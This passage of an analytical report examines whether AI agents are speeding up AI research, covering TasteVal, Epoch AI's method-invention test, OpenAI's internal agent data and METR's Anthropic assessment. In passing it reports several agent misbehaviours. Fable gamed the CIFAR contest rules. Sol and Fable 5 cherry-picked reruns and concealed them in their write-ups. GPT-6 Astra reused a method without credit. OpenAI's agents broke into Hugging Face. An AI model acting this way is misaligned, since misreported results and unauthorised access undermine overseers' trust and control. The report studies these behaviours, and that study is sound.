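| Making existing code faster | Time it and compare the outputs | Seconds to hours | Errors on inputs nobody tested |
| Improving a training method on small models | Train with and without the change | Hours to days | Whether it was luck, and whether it works on large models |
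| Choosing the recipe for a leading model | Train the model | Three months or more | Which of the many changes helped |
| Designing evaluations, choosing research directions | Ask experts, or wait for results | Months or years | Most of what one wants to know |

Only the first kind of work is as checkable as a proof, and it is a small part of what AI companies do. Speeding up code is almost as checkable. Patel's argument depends mostly on the third kind, small training experiments, where the check is automatic but can be wrong.

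Errors in the check matter a great deal to anyone testing many ideas. Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes to a training method, and ten of them help. If an experiment detects all ten but also approves 5% of the useless ones by chance, about 60 changes pass, and only one in six of those works. Lean's kernels accept essentially no false proofs, so mathematicians can run thousands of attempts and keep whatever passes.

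For small models, repeating the experiment on the 60 changes that passed would take fairly little compute and leave the ten good ones and two or three bad ones. Agents could do this all day, which is a fair point in Patel's favour. But repetition doesn't help when a change improves small models and does nothing for large ones, because the small experiment gives the same misleading result every time. Detecting this takes a large training run, and even the richest companies can afford few of those.

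## Agents that run experiments: can they shorten the research cycle?

Large training runs are slow and expensive. An agent that writes code in minutes may have to wait days or months to learn whether the code helped, so how much agents speed up research depends on how much research time is spent waiting for results.

### Ten days, stage by stage

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages. Researchers come up with ideas and choose among them. They design an experiment, which includes writing and debugging code and collecting data. They run it, sometimes on many machines at once, and watch for faults. Then they analyse the results, which help them decide what to try next.

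AI helps with all four, but it has got furthest with coding. In one study, models predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. There was little data on how well AI could manage training runs, but in July 2026 OpenAI announced that an agent had handled much of a training run. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, the agent needed only a fairly vague prompt.

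Suppose one cycle takes ten days: one for the idea, four for coding, four for the run and one for analysis. Agents that code and analyse ten times faster cut those five days to half a day. The cycle then takes 5.5 days, so research goes 1.8 times as fast, not ten times. In general,

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

where f is the share of the cycle that agents take over and s is how many times faster they do it. Here f is 0.5 and s is 10. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

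| What agents do | Ideas | Coding | Run | Analysis | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Code and analyse 10 times faster | 1 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Code and analyse instantly | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Code, analyse and find ideas instantly | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Code and analyse 10 times faster, and halve the run | 1 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 2.9 |

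Once agents code and analyse ten times faster, halving the run time shortens the cycle more than making every other stage instant, so agents that make training code run faster are especially valuable. The other stages matter less as runs get longer. If a run takes 90 days instead of four, coding and analysing ten times faster speeds up the cycle by only 5%.

Forecasters therefore distinguish overall progress from labour uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes the human part of research. In the ten-day example, AI cuts six days of human work to 1.5, a labour uplift of 4, but the whole cycle becomes only 1.8 times faster.

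Researchers can measure such gains by randomly assigning people different AI models. In the pilot experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This is also a 1.8-fold speed-up, but it is relative to working with the older model rather than without AI, and it excludes time spent waiting.

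### What parallel runs add

A team can also test many ideas at once. Suppose each idea has a 5% chance of working, independently of the others. A team that tests one idea per 5.5-day cycle needs an average of 20 cycles, or 110 days, to find one that works. If it tests 20 at a time, 64% of cycles produce at least one success, and the average wait falls to about nine days. The team runs about 31 experiments instead of 20, so it uses just over 50% more computation, but it needs 20 times as many chips at once.

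The extra chips don't speed up research in which each experiment depends on the result of the last. A method that takes 20 sequential steps to work out still takes 110 days. Parallel runs let a team try more in each round, but they don't shorten what Ord calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop.

The chips are also expensive. OpenRSI, a research community building tests for agents that develop AI models, has a sample task in training a language model from scratch. It lists one run at 18,432 hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Finishing that run in four days takes 192 chips. Twenty such runs at once take 3,840 chips and cost about $920,000 at $2.50 per chip per hour, the price that Jaffe and Sherburn use in *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well models choose experiments. Agents can suggest thousands of ideas almost for free, so choosing which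 ones to test becomes more important.

### Loops that already work

In 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, one of the simplest automated research loops. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes it in a survey of the field. An agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model briefly, checks the result against a fixed target, such as lower prediction error or greater efficiency, and then tries another change. The agent has wide freedom to change the code but cannot change the target, and it can run many trials unsupervised.

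The company Prime Intellect ran a larger loop of this kind on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. Kirgis and colleagues list this effort among the cases in which agents beat human experts. In a later round, Prime Intellect cut the agents off from the internet, because earlier agents had struggled to find new ideas and might have relied too much on published changes. Models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None produced a fundamentally new method, and all the winning ingredients resembled existing ones.

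In a similar contest, entrants try to shorten the training of an image classifier that must reach 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. According to the LessWrong post *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly just shortened the training schedule, which had some slack. Every run cut it from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Fable set a new record by making deeper changes to the classifier and to how the program used the chip. It also exploited the wording of the rules in ways that went against their purpose.

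Some loops improve the agent itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents modify their own code, and the system keeps the versions that score well on programming benchmarks. AIDE2, from the company Weco, improves the tools and instructions of an automated experiment loop and tests each change on separate benchmarks. These loops more closely resemble the one in the takeoff argument, but they improve the software around a language model, not the model itself.

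The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, covers the whole research cycle. It generates an idea, writes and runs the experiments, and writes up the results as a paper. *Nature* has published an account of the pipeline. The second version needs no code template from a person and explores a tree of possible experiments, so it can pursue several lines and continue from the promising ones. In 2025, Sakana submitted three AI-generated papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, where human reviewers scored them without knowing which papers were AI-generated. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana then withdrew it, as agreed in advance.

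This shows that an automated pipeline can get from an idea to an acceptable workshop paper, but it is weak evidence of the research's quality. Kirgis and colleagues point out that conference reviewing is very noisy. When NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Developers can also generate papers cheaply, submit many and publicise the ones that are accepted. METR (2026) warns of the same bias towards successes in reports of AI's contributions to AI research.

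Trehan and Chopra (2026) avoided this problem by reporting all four of their attempts in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. Their pipeline used six agents, one for each stage. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper accepted by Agents4Science, an experimental conference that required an AI as first author.

### Choosing experiments: TasteVal

Research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, is distinct from the ability to run them. Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal to measure it separately from programming. The model under test acts as the researcher and describes experiments in words, but it can't write or run their code. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, does the coding and reports the results. The researcher then designs the next experiment.

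Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 and must finish within five days. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that no model can learn them in training, but they published a sample. In it, the researcher has about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must select 500 million to train a small model. The score is the model's prediction error averaged across the languages, so Zulu, with only 12 million tokens, counts as much as Mandarin, with 1.47 billion. The researcher can delete words or lines, repeat documents, change their order and adjust some training settings, but it can't add text or alter the training program.

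An obvious first experiment gives every language an equal share, which means going through the Zulu text between four and five times. The researcher then has to decide what to try next. It could filter out spam, repeat the Zulu text less often or change the learning rate. Each test uses up some of the 40 hours.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert for 4 to 16 hours of background reading, then gave them the same coding agent and budgets as the models. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

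The main measure is a compute multiplier. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost $282 per attempt on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

In the ten-day example, a multiplier of 2.3 would cut the four-day run to about 1.7 days. With faster coding and analysis as well, the cycle would take 3.2 days, making research about three times as fast. The confidence interval gives a range of about two to four times. But the result comes from small experiments on a single chip, and researchers at a leading company may be better at choosing large experiments.

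TasteVal also reports that the best models' compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results, regardless of how quickly they got there, has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

Both can be true because progress on a task slows as the easy gains run out. Suppose an expert scores 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40, and a model always scores 11% higher. The model reaches 1.0 in 20 hours, half the expert's time, so its multiplier is 2 even though its scores are only 11% higher. The multiplier matters most for how quickly a company can get a given result, while the slower trend is a better guide to how much further the research gets on a fixed budget.

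More reasoning may also have helped. Jaffe and Sherburn made one model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Its efficiency rose by 38%, but the confidence interval ran from a 14% loss to a 118% gain. The model began to predict results and to list conditions for stopping an experiment early. These habits could save running time, because an experiment with a predictable result isn't worth running. Models are getting better at such predictions, but on the current trend they won't come close to the limit set by random noise until about 2030.

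The models also handled noisy results poorly. The best human experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

### Inventing a method: Epoch AI's test

TasteVal supplies the problem and rewards any legitimate way of improving the score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a harder task that Epoch AI set in October 2026. Models had to invent a new training method as good as one that people had recently published but that they had never seen.

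*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the human method, SDPO. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model a single reward for each attempt, which doesn't show where a failed program went wrong. SDPO also uses text such as error messages. The model acts as its own teacher, turning this text into much more detailed feedback on its answer.

Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, without internet access. The agents had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and repeat. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over a strong existing method. But Sol's method made training much slower, and at equal training time the figure fell to 15%. That gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

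Both models overstated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs and picked the best scores, which can make a useless method look good. If chance gives the scores a standard deviation of half a point, the best of ten identical runs will beat the average by about 0.8 points. The transcripts show that both models knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

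People have to check the agents' work, which reduces the time they save. If checking took two days per cycle in the ten-day example, instead of the 0.1 days that agents need for analysis, the cycle would grow from 5.5 days to 7.4, and the speed-up would fall from 1.8 to less than 1.4.

Epoch AI also tested two newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method, got several bad results and gave up. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper. So besides lacking ideas, the models had trouble getting a known idea to work.

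The comparison is still harsh on the agents in one respect, because Epoch AI picked SDPO knowing that it had worked, and nobody knows how many research teams tried to invent a training method in the same period and failed. For a fair human baseline, several experts would get the same starting code and 3,000 GPU-hours, and some of them would probably invent nothing useful either.

### A research question without a score

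Kirgis and colleagues did not use an automatic score. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and had the papers' authors grade the results. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data given to a model for tabular data differ from the expected data.

Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model and a separate budget for experiments. The agents could use the web and hand work to other agents. The first paper scored 2 and the second scored 1 on a scale from 1 ("Strong Reject") to 6 ("Strong Accept").

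The agents did all the engineering. They set up machines, repaired crashes, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most of the colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed in advance had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

The agents ran into trouble when those ideas failed. The agent working on personas had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on tests too small to justify rejecting them. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of starting again, it wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had looked for could not work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

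The agents could ask AI reviewers for feedback, and the review agent they used most often never recommended acceptance. Those reviews raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, it used up the budget in just over two days but made most of the same mistakes.

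Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they disclose this. Still, these biases are unlikely to explain scores as low as 1 and 2, especially as the AI reviewers also rejected the papers.

If a model can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its judgement as a reward in reinforcement learning, as they do with programs that check mathematical answers. This could lead to fast improvement. But both papers in this test were bad, so we can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

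### Why the results differ

Some of the gap between these results arises because Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in the other two tests. But TasteVal also tested Opus 4.8, the model that wrote the two rejected papers, and found a compute multiplier of 0.84, with a confidence interval of 0.45 to 1.78. So the same model could choose experiments almost as efficiently as the best human expert and still fail badly at open-ended research.

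A clear score accounts for part of the difference. TasteVal's researcher could usually tell within ten minutes of training a model whether it had improved. Jaffe and Sherburn created versions of four tasks without a visible score. The researcher knew that a hidden test existed, but not how it worked. Hiding the score cut Opus 5.0's multiplier from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison had been able to see their scores. But the direction of the change fits the results of Kirgis and colleagues.

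Sol and Fable 5 could measure their progress, so a missing score can't explain Epoch AI's result. They failed at invention, which TasteVal did not require. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' submitted solutions, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. The same was true of about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs. But none of the human experts' solutions contained one either. About 72% of them combined known methods, 20% adjusted an existing recipe and 8% changed a known component. A week with one chip may be too little for an invention, or the tasks may not have needed one.

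The tests also compare AI with different kinds of human work. TasteVal's experts had the same 40 hours of computing as the models, while the two NeurIPS papers took months of research and far more computing. Opus 5.5 can outperform an expert over a week, but AI still falls well short of what a good team achieves in several months.

Whether agents could cause a takeoff depends largely on which kind of work drives AI progress, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of that work is open-ended. If progress comes mostly from thousands of small, measurable improvements, TasteVal is the better guide, and agents may soon speed up research a great deal. According to The Decoder, Anthropic estimates that people still make less than 10% of decisions about research direction. But a few of those decisions could matter more than all the others. Training models to reason was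 such a decision, and these tests provide no evidence that the agents of 2026 could have come up with the idea.

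## OpenAI's measurements of agents in its own research

OpenAI's researchers use agents all day, and in 2026 the company published two reports on what those agents did. *Research acceleration* (2026) came out on 6 September, and a second report with the same main title followed on 18 November. Outsiders can't check the figures, and OpenAI calls its methods preliminary. But the figures describe real research, with its unclear requests and broken systems, whereas the tests in the last section used prepared problems.

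### The automated research intern

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and in its first report it announced that it had succeeded. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This system would still work under human supervision, but it would advance deep learning, so each version could help improve the next.

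Unlike the intern, which gets a problem from somebody else, the researcher would have to find problems worth solving. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The definition of an intern doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed or how much direction it may need.

At the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

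### More agents, more experiments

In the table, the March spending figure comes from the investor Tunguz, and the October figures and March success rates come from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Measure | March 2026 | Mid-August | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median agent use per researcher per day, at list prices | $14 | over $600 | $2,400 |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | under 1 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
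| Unassisted success, tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% | – | 46% |
| Unassisted success, tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% | – | 35% |

Spending per researcher rose about 170-fold in seven months, while the success rate on the shorter tasks doubled. Researchers also delegated far more work, so the number of finished tasks must have grown much more than the success rate. But spending does not measure how much the agents contribute. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day, which would come to about $600,000 over a working year. A few researchers use much more, up to $23,000 a day according to Udinmwen (2026) in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half…*.

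An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, and several agents can run at once. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the August figure of 3.1 therefore means 24.8 hours of running time for every eight-hour human day. It doesn't mean that agents did the work of three people, because an agent that spends eight hours failing to repair a program adds far more to the total than one that repairs it in ten minutes.

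Agent output also grew outside research. According to separate figures from OpenAI, median agent output in June 2026 was 56 times higher than in November 2025 in the research department, 32 times higher in customer support and 13 times higher in the legal department. Much of the increase probably reflects better agents and changing habits across the company. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

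OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of the total.

OpenAI's researchers seem to be asking colleagues for less technical help now that agents provide it. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had failed, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding its sessions. Posts in a main technical support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other channel staffed by people that took up the questions. This is better evidence of a speed-up than the spending, because a researcher who gets an answer from an agent no longer has to wait for a colleague. However, waiting for a colleague's help is only one of many kinds of delay in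 research.

Researchers were also running more experiments, and in August the number per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company warns that agents can't account for all of the increase, because its computing power had also grown significantly. The count also doesn't separate useful experiments from the kind of repeated runs that Sol and Fable 5 used to inflate their scores.

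On 7 August, OpenAI restricted where its Astra models could run after preliminary signs that they might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra models fell by 59%, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had plenty of other uses for the chips. When demand for chips is this high, agents that prepare experiments faster will partly just lengthen the queue to run them.

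### Feeling faster and being faster

OpenAI also surveyed 101 of its staff on how much of their team they would give up in exchange for three months with the best agents. The median answer was 40%. If a team's output were proportional to its size, 60% of the people with agents would do as much as the whole team without them, a labour uplift of about 1.7. In the ten-day research cycle from the last section, that would cut the six days of human work to 3.6 and speed up the whole cycle by a factor of 1.3.

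Nobody in the survey actually had to give up a colleague, and people can be wrong about their own speed. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers did some of their tasks with AI and others without it. The developers thought AI made them faster, but it made them slower. One likely reason is that people notice the effort of writing code by hand but easily overlook the time they spend waiting for a model and correcting its output. If people can mistake a slowdown for a speed-up, a survey can't establish whether AI makes them faster or slower, let alone by how much.

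That result applies to the models of early 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers last winter, includes newer data suggesting that more recent models speed developers up meaningfully. But METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable, for two reasons.

First, some developers declined to take part, or withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most, because they might have been assigned to work without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take three hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the rest, reducing the total from 30 hours to 20. If the developer withholds those five tasks, the trial will show no benefit.

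Second, many developers now run several agents at once. Someone who used to finish a task in two hours might now work on four tasks simultaneously and finish them all in three hours instead of eight. Anyone who timed each task separately would see a 50% slowdown and get the direction of the change wrong, as the developers did in 2025.

METR's November pilot compared Fable 5 with the older Opus 4.6. It avoids the first problem because everyone gets an AI and works on the same assigned task. But its result is relative to the older model, so there is still no good experimental estimate of how much agents speed up a whole company's research. The estimate from OpenAI's survey could be too high or too low.

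### How often the agents succeed

Success rates are more relevant than running time. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent review records of researchers' sessions, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the attempt had worked. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The human times are therefore a model's estimates, whereas METR timed paid professionals. The remaining tasks may also be better defined than those excluded.

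In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. An agent that needs occasional correction can still be very useful, but someone has to notice when it goes wrong.

According to Udinmwen, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. The people OpenAI interviewed also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", a common term for abundant, poor-quality output. Poor analysis can do more damage than a crashed program because it is less obvious and may misdirect the next experiment.

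This unevenness makes the improvement from 23% to 46% harder to interpret. The mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate. If checks on training runs made up 20% of tasks and inference code the other 80%, agents with the success rates above would finish 36% of them. If the checks rose to 60%, the same agents would finish 57%. Researchers could also hand over harder tasks of the same length as they come to trust agents, which would hide some of the progress.

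In the interviews, staff credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights for the first stage of training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If they are right, agents have begun to contribute to the part of research where they were weakest in the October tests, though "helped to generate" could describe anything from a decisive idea to a useful list of suggestions. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last. OpenAI's safety assessment, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, a threshold that none of the company's previously released models had met.

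Drawing a curve of the kind METR uses through each of the two pairs of success rates gives a rough estimate of time horizons on OpenAI's real work. This treats the tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale. The estimated 50% horizon was 51 minutes in March and two hours and 13 minutes in October, so it doubled about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months for METR's benchmark horizon. On the October curve, agents would finish about 17% of three-day tasks without help, so OpenAI's intern can do tasks of "a few days", but most attempts would need a person to step in.

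If the 50% horizon doubles every five months, it will reach about 23 hours, or three working days, by March 2028, the date of OpenAI's next goal. Research projects that produce a new training method take much longer. OpenAI may still meet its goal with people supervising, but a system that completes such projects mostly on its own would require faster progress.

### Twelve minutes or 27 hours

On 21 November, three days after OpenAI's second report, Naam used its data to criticize the charts behind many takeoff forecasts. He compared two estimates of the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. The first converts a model's ECI score into the time horizon expected on METR's tests, which gives 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. The second is based on success rates on real work inside OpenAI and inside Google, which published similar data with its Gemini 4 Argon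 model. It gives only about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. The first estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

Those ratios are partly due to comparing the best models anywhere with whatever the two companies' staff were using. When Naam matched the models, the extrapolations were still 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. He also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, so the gap was widening.

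Naam attributes this to the bias towards tidy, automatically scored tasks that Ord also noted. He credits METR with working to correct that bias in Kinniment and colleagues' November update.

The rough October curve gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, close to Naam's figure of twelve. Such a short horizon is consistent with agents finishing almost half of tasks that last two to four hours, because success in OpenAI's data changes slowly with task length. Going from 50% to 80% success requires tasks only an eighth as long.

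Measuring at 80% rather than 50% also makes progress look slower. Between March and October, the 80% horizon on these curves rose only from 13 to 16 minutes, while the 50% horizon more than doubled. Naam's finding of slow growth may therefore hold for reliability but not for ability more generally. These 80% figures are extrapolated well beyond the two points each curve is based on, so OpenAI's results on short tasks are a better basis for estimating the 80% horizon.

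### How far the objections succeed

Naam lists three objections to his argument: that the ECI may be the wrong index, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some real tasks are impossible.

The size of the gap depends on the index used. The 26.7-hour figure was converted from other benchmarks, whereas METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring. If that horizon doubled every 3.6 months from April, it would have reached about eight hours by September, or 40 times OpenAI's internal figure instead of 133. The objection therefore accounts for much of the 133-fold gap, but the remaining gap is about as big as the one Naam found for matched models.

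The ECI's emphasis on mathematics explains very little of the rest. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the overall index and 164 on a version limited to software engineering. The two-point difference is equivalent to about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace.

Anthropic's lead doesn't explain much either. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 on the software index, three points above GPT-6 Astra. That is about 11 weeks of progress, enough to make time horizons 1.6 times as long. Anthropic may have been further ahead with unreleased models, but the matched comparison compares OpenAI's and Google's models with their own scores, so a lead at a third company can't account for that gap. Such a lead could only mean that agents do better inside Anthropic, and Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't published comparable data.

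The objection about impossible tasks is the most serious. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault that is in somebody else's system, or to make an unworkable idea work, and a person would fail at these tasks too. Benchmarks contain few such tasks because the designers usually know that someone can finish them. In real work, impossible tasks limit the success rate. If 20% of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, and any weaker agent would have no 80% horizon.

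The table shows how the rough curves from OpenAI's data change if a fixed share of the tasks is impossible and the horizon covers only the rest.

| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 15% | 17 minutes | 34 minutes | 1.9 times |
| 40% | 34 minutes | 145 minutes | 4.2 times |

If 15% of the tasks were impossible, the estimated horizon for October would only double, and the gap would shrink from 33 times to about 16. If 40% were impossible, the gap would shrink to about four times, and the horizon would double every 3.4 months, slightly faster than in METR's measurements. Forty per cent seems high for work that skilled researchers chose to delegate, especially as OpenAI excluded unclear outcomes. But nobody outside OpenAI has counted the impossible tasks. OpenAI could resolve much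 of this uncertainty by having people attempt a random sample of the tasks on which its agents failed.

METR bases its human times on contractors who are new to the work, which is another reason to expect a gap. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time for a researcher who knows the code, it will give a shorter time for the same work.

Naam is right that a one-day horizon on benchmarks doesn't mean an agent can reliably finish a day of real research. His argument that progress on real work is slow is weaker, because it depends on an 80% success standard, which impossible tasks badly distort. The five-month doubling time at 50% success may be more informative on the question of a takeoff. That pace is slower than the benchmarks suggest but still fast, and it was measured on the kind of work that would have to speed up for a takeoff.

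### The models that came out

If agents have greatly accelerated OpenAI's research, its models should eventually improve faster. OpenAI tracks this in its November report with its own version of the ECI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer uses the public index and finds only one change in OpenAI's rate of improvement, which roughly doubled in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, and has been about constant since. Agents can't have caused that change, because they were still too weak to help much with research.

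GPT-6 Astra fits the same steady trend. Extending Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models predicts a score of about 165 for September 2026, one point below what the model scored. So the enormous growth in agent use between March and August had not visibly changed the trend by then.

This is weaker evidence against acceleration than it looks. METR describes capability trends as a lagging measure, since faster research shows up only once a finished model contains the results. In March the median OpenAI researcher was still spending $14 a day on agents, and much of the work behind GPT-6 Astra must have predated the surge. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks that summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GPT-6.2 Astra, to which Codex reportedly contributed ideas, is a better test, but it will take several more releases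 to distinguish a steeper trend from one good model.

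## METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed

OpenAI's models had stayed on their old trend up to September, but Anthropic's seem to have left theirs. On 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI now accounted for most of the increase. If METR is right, progress has sped up at one company or more and AI is the main cause, which answers two of the three questions about a takeoff for that company. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calls the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

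### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's assessment inside Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It also saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding it up, and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's account as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

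The data covered unreleased Anthropic models. METR did not ask to try them, but it learned when Anthropic had made each one available to most employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, considers these dates among the most useful in the assessment because they allow unreleased models to be placed on the same timeline as public ones. A chart of public releases alone lags behind the models that Anthropic's researchers are already using.

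Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

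Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although they give it access and free use of their models. METR discloses that one team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

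### About twice as fast, within wide limits

METR used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare progress since October 2025 with progress in the 19 months before. Bot Mutiny gives the results, and the table shows them as months of progress at the old rate.

| Analysis | Speed relative to the old rate | Past progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 23 months |
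| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 months |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 months |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 17 months |

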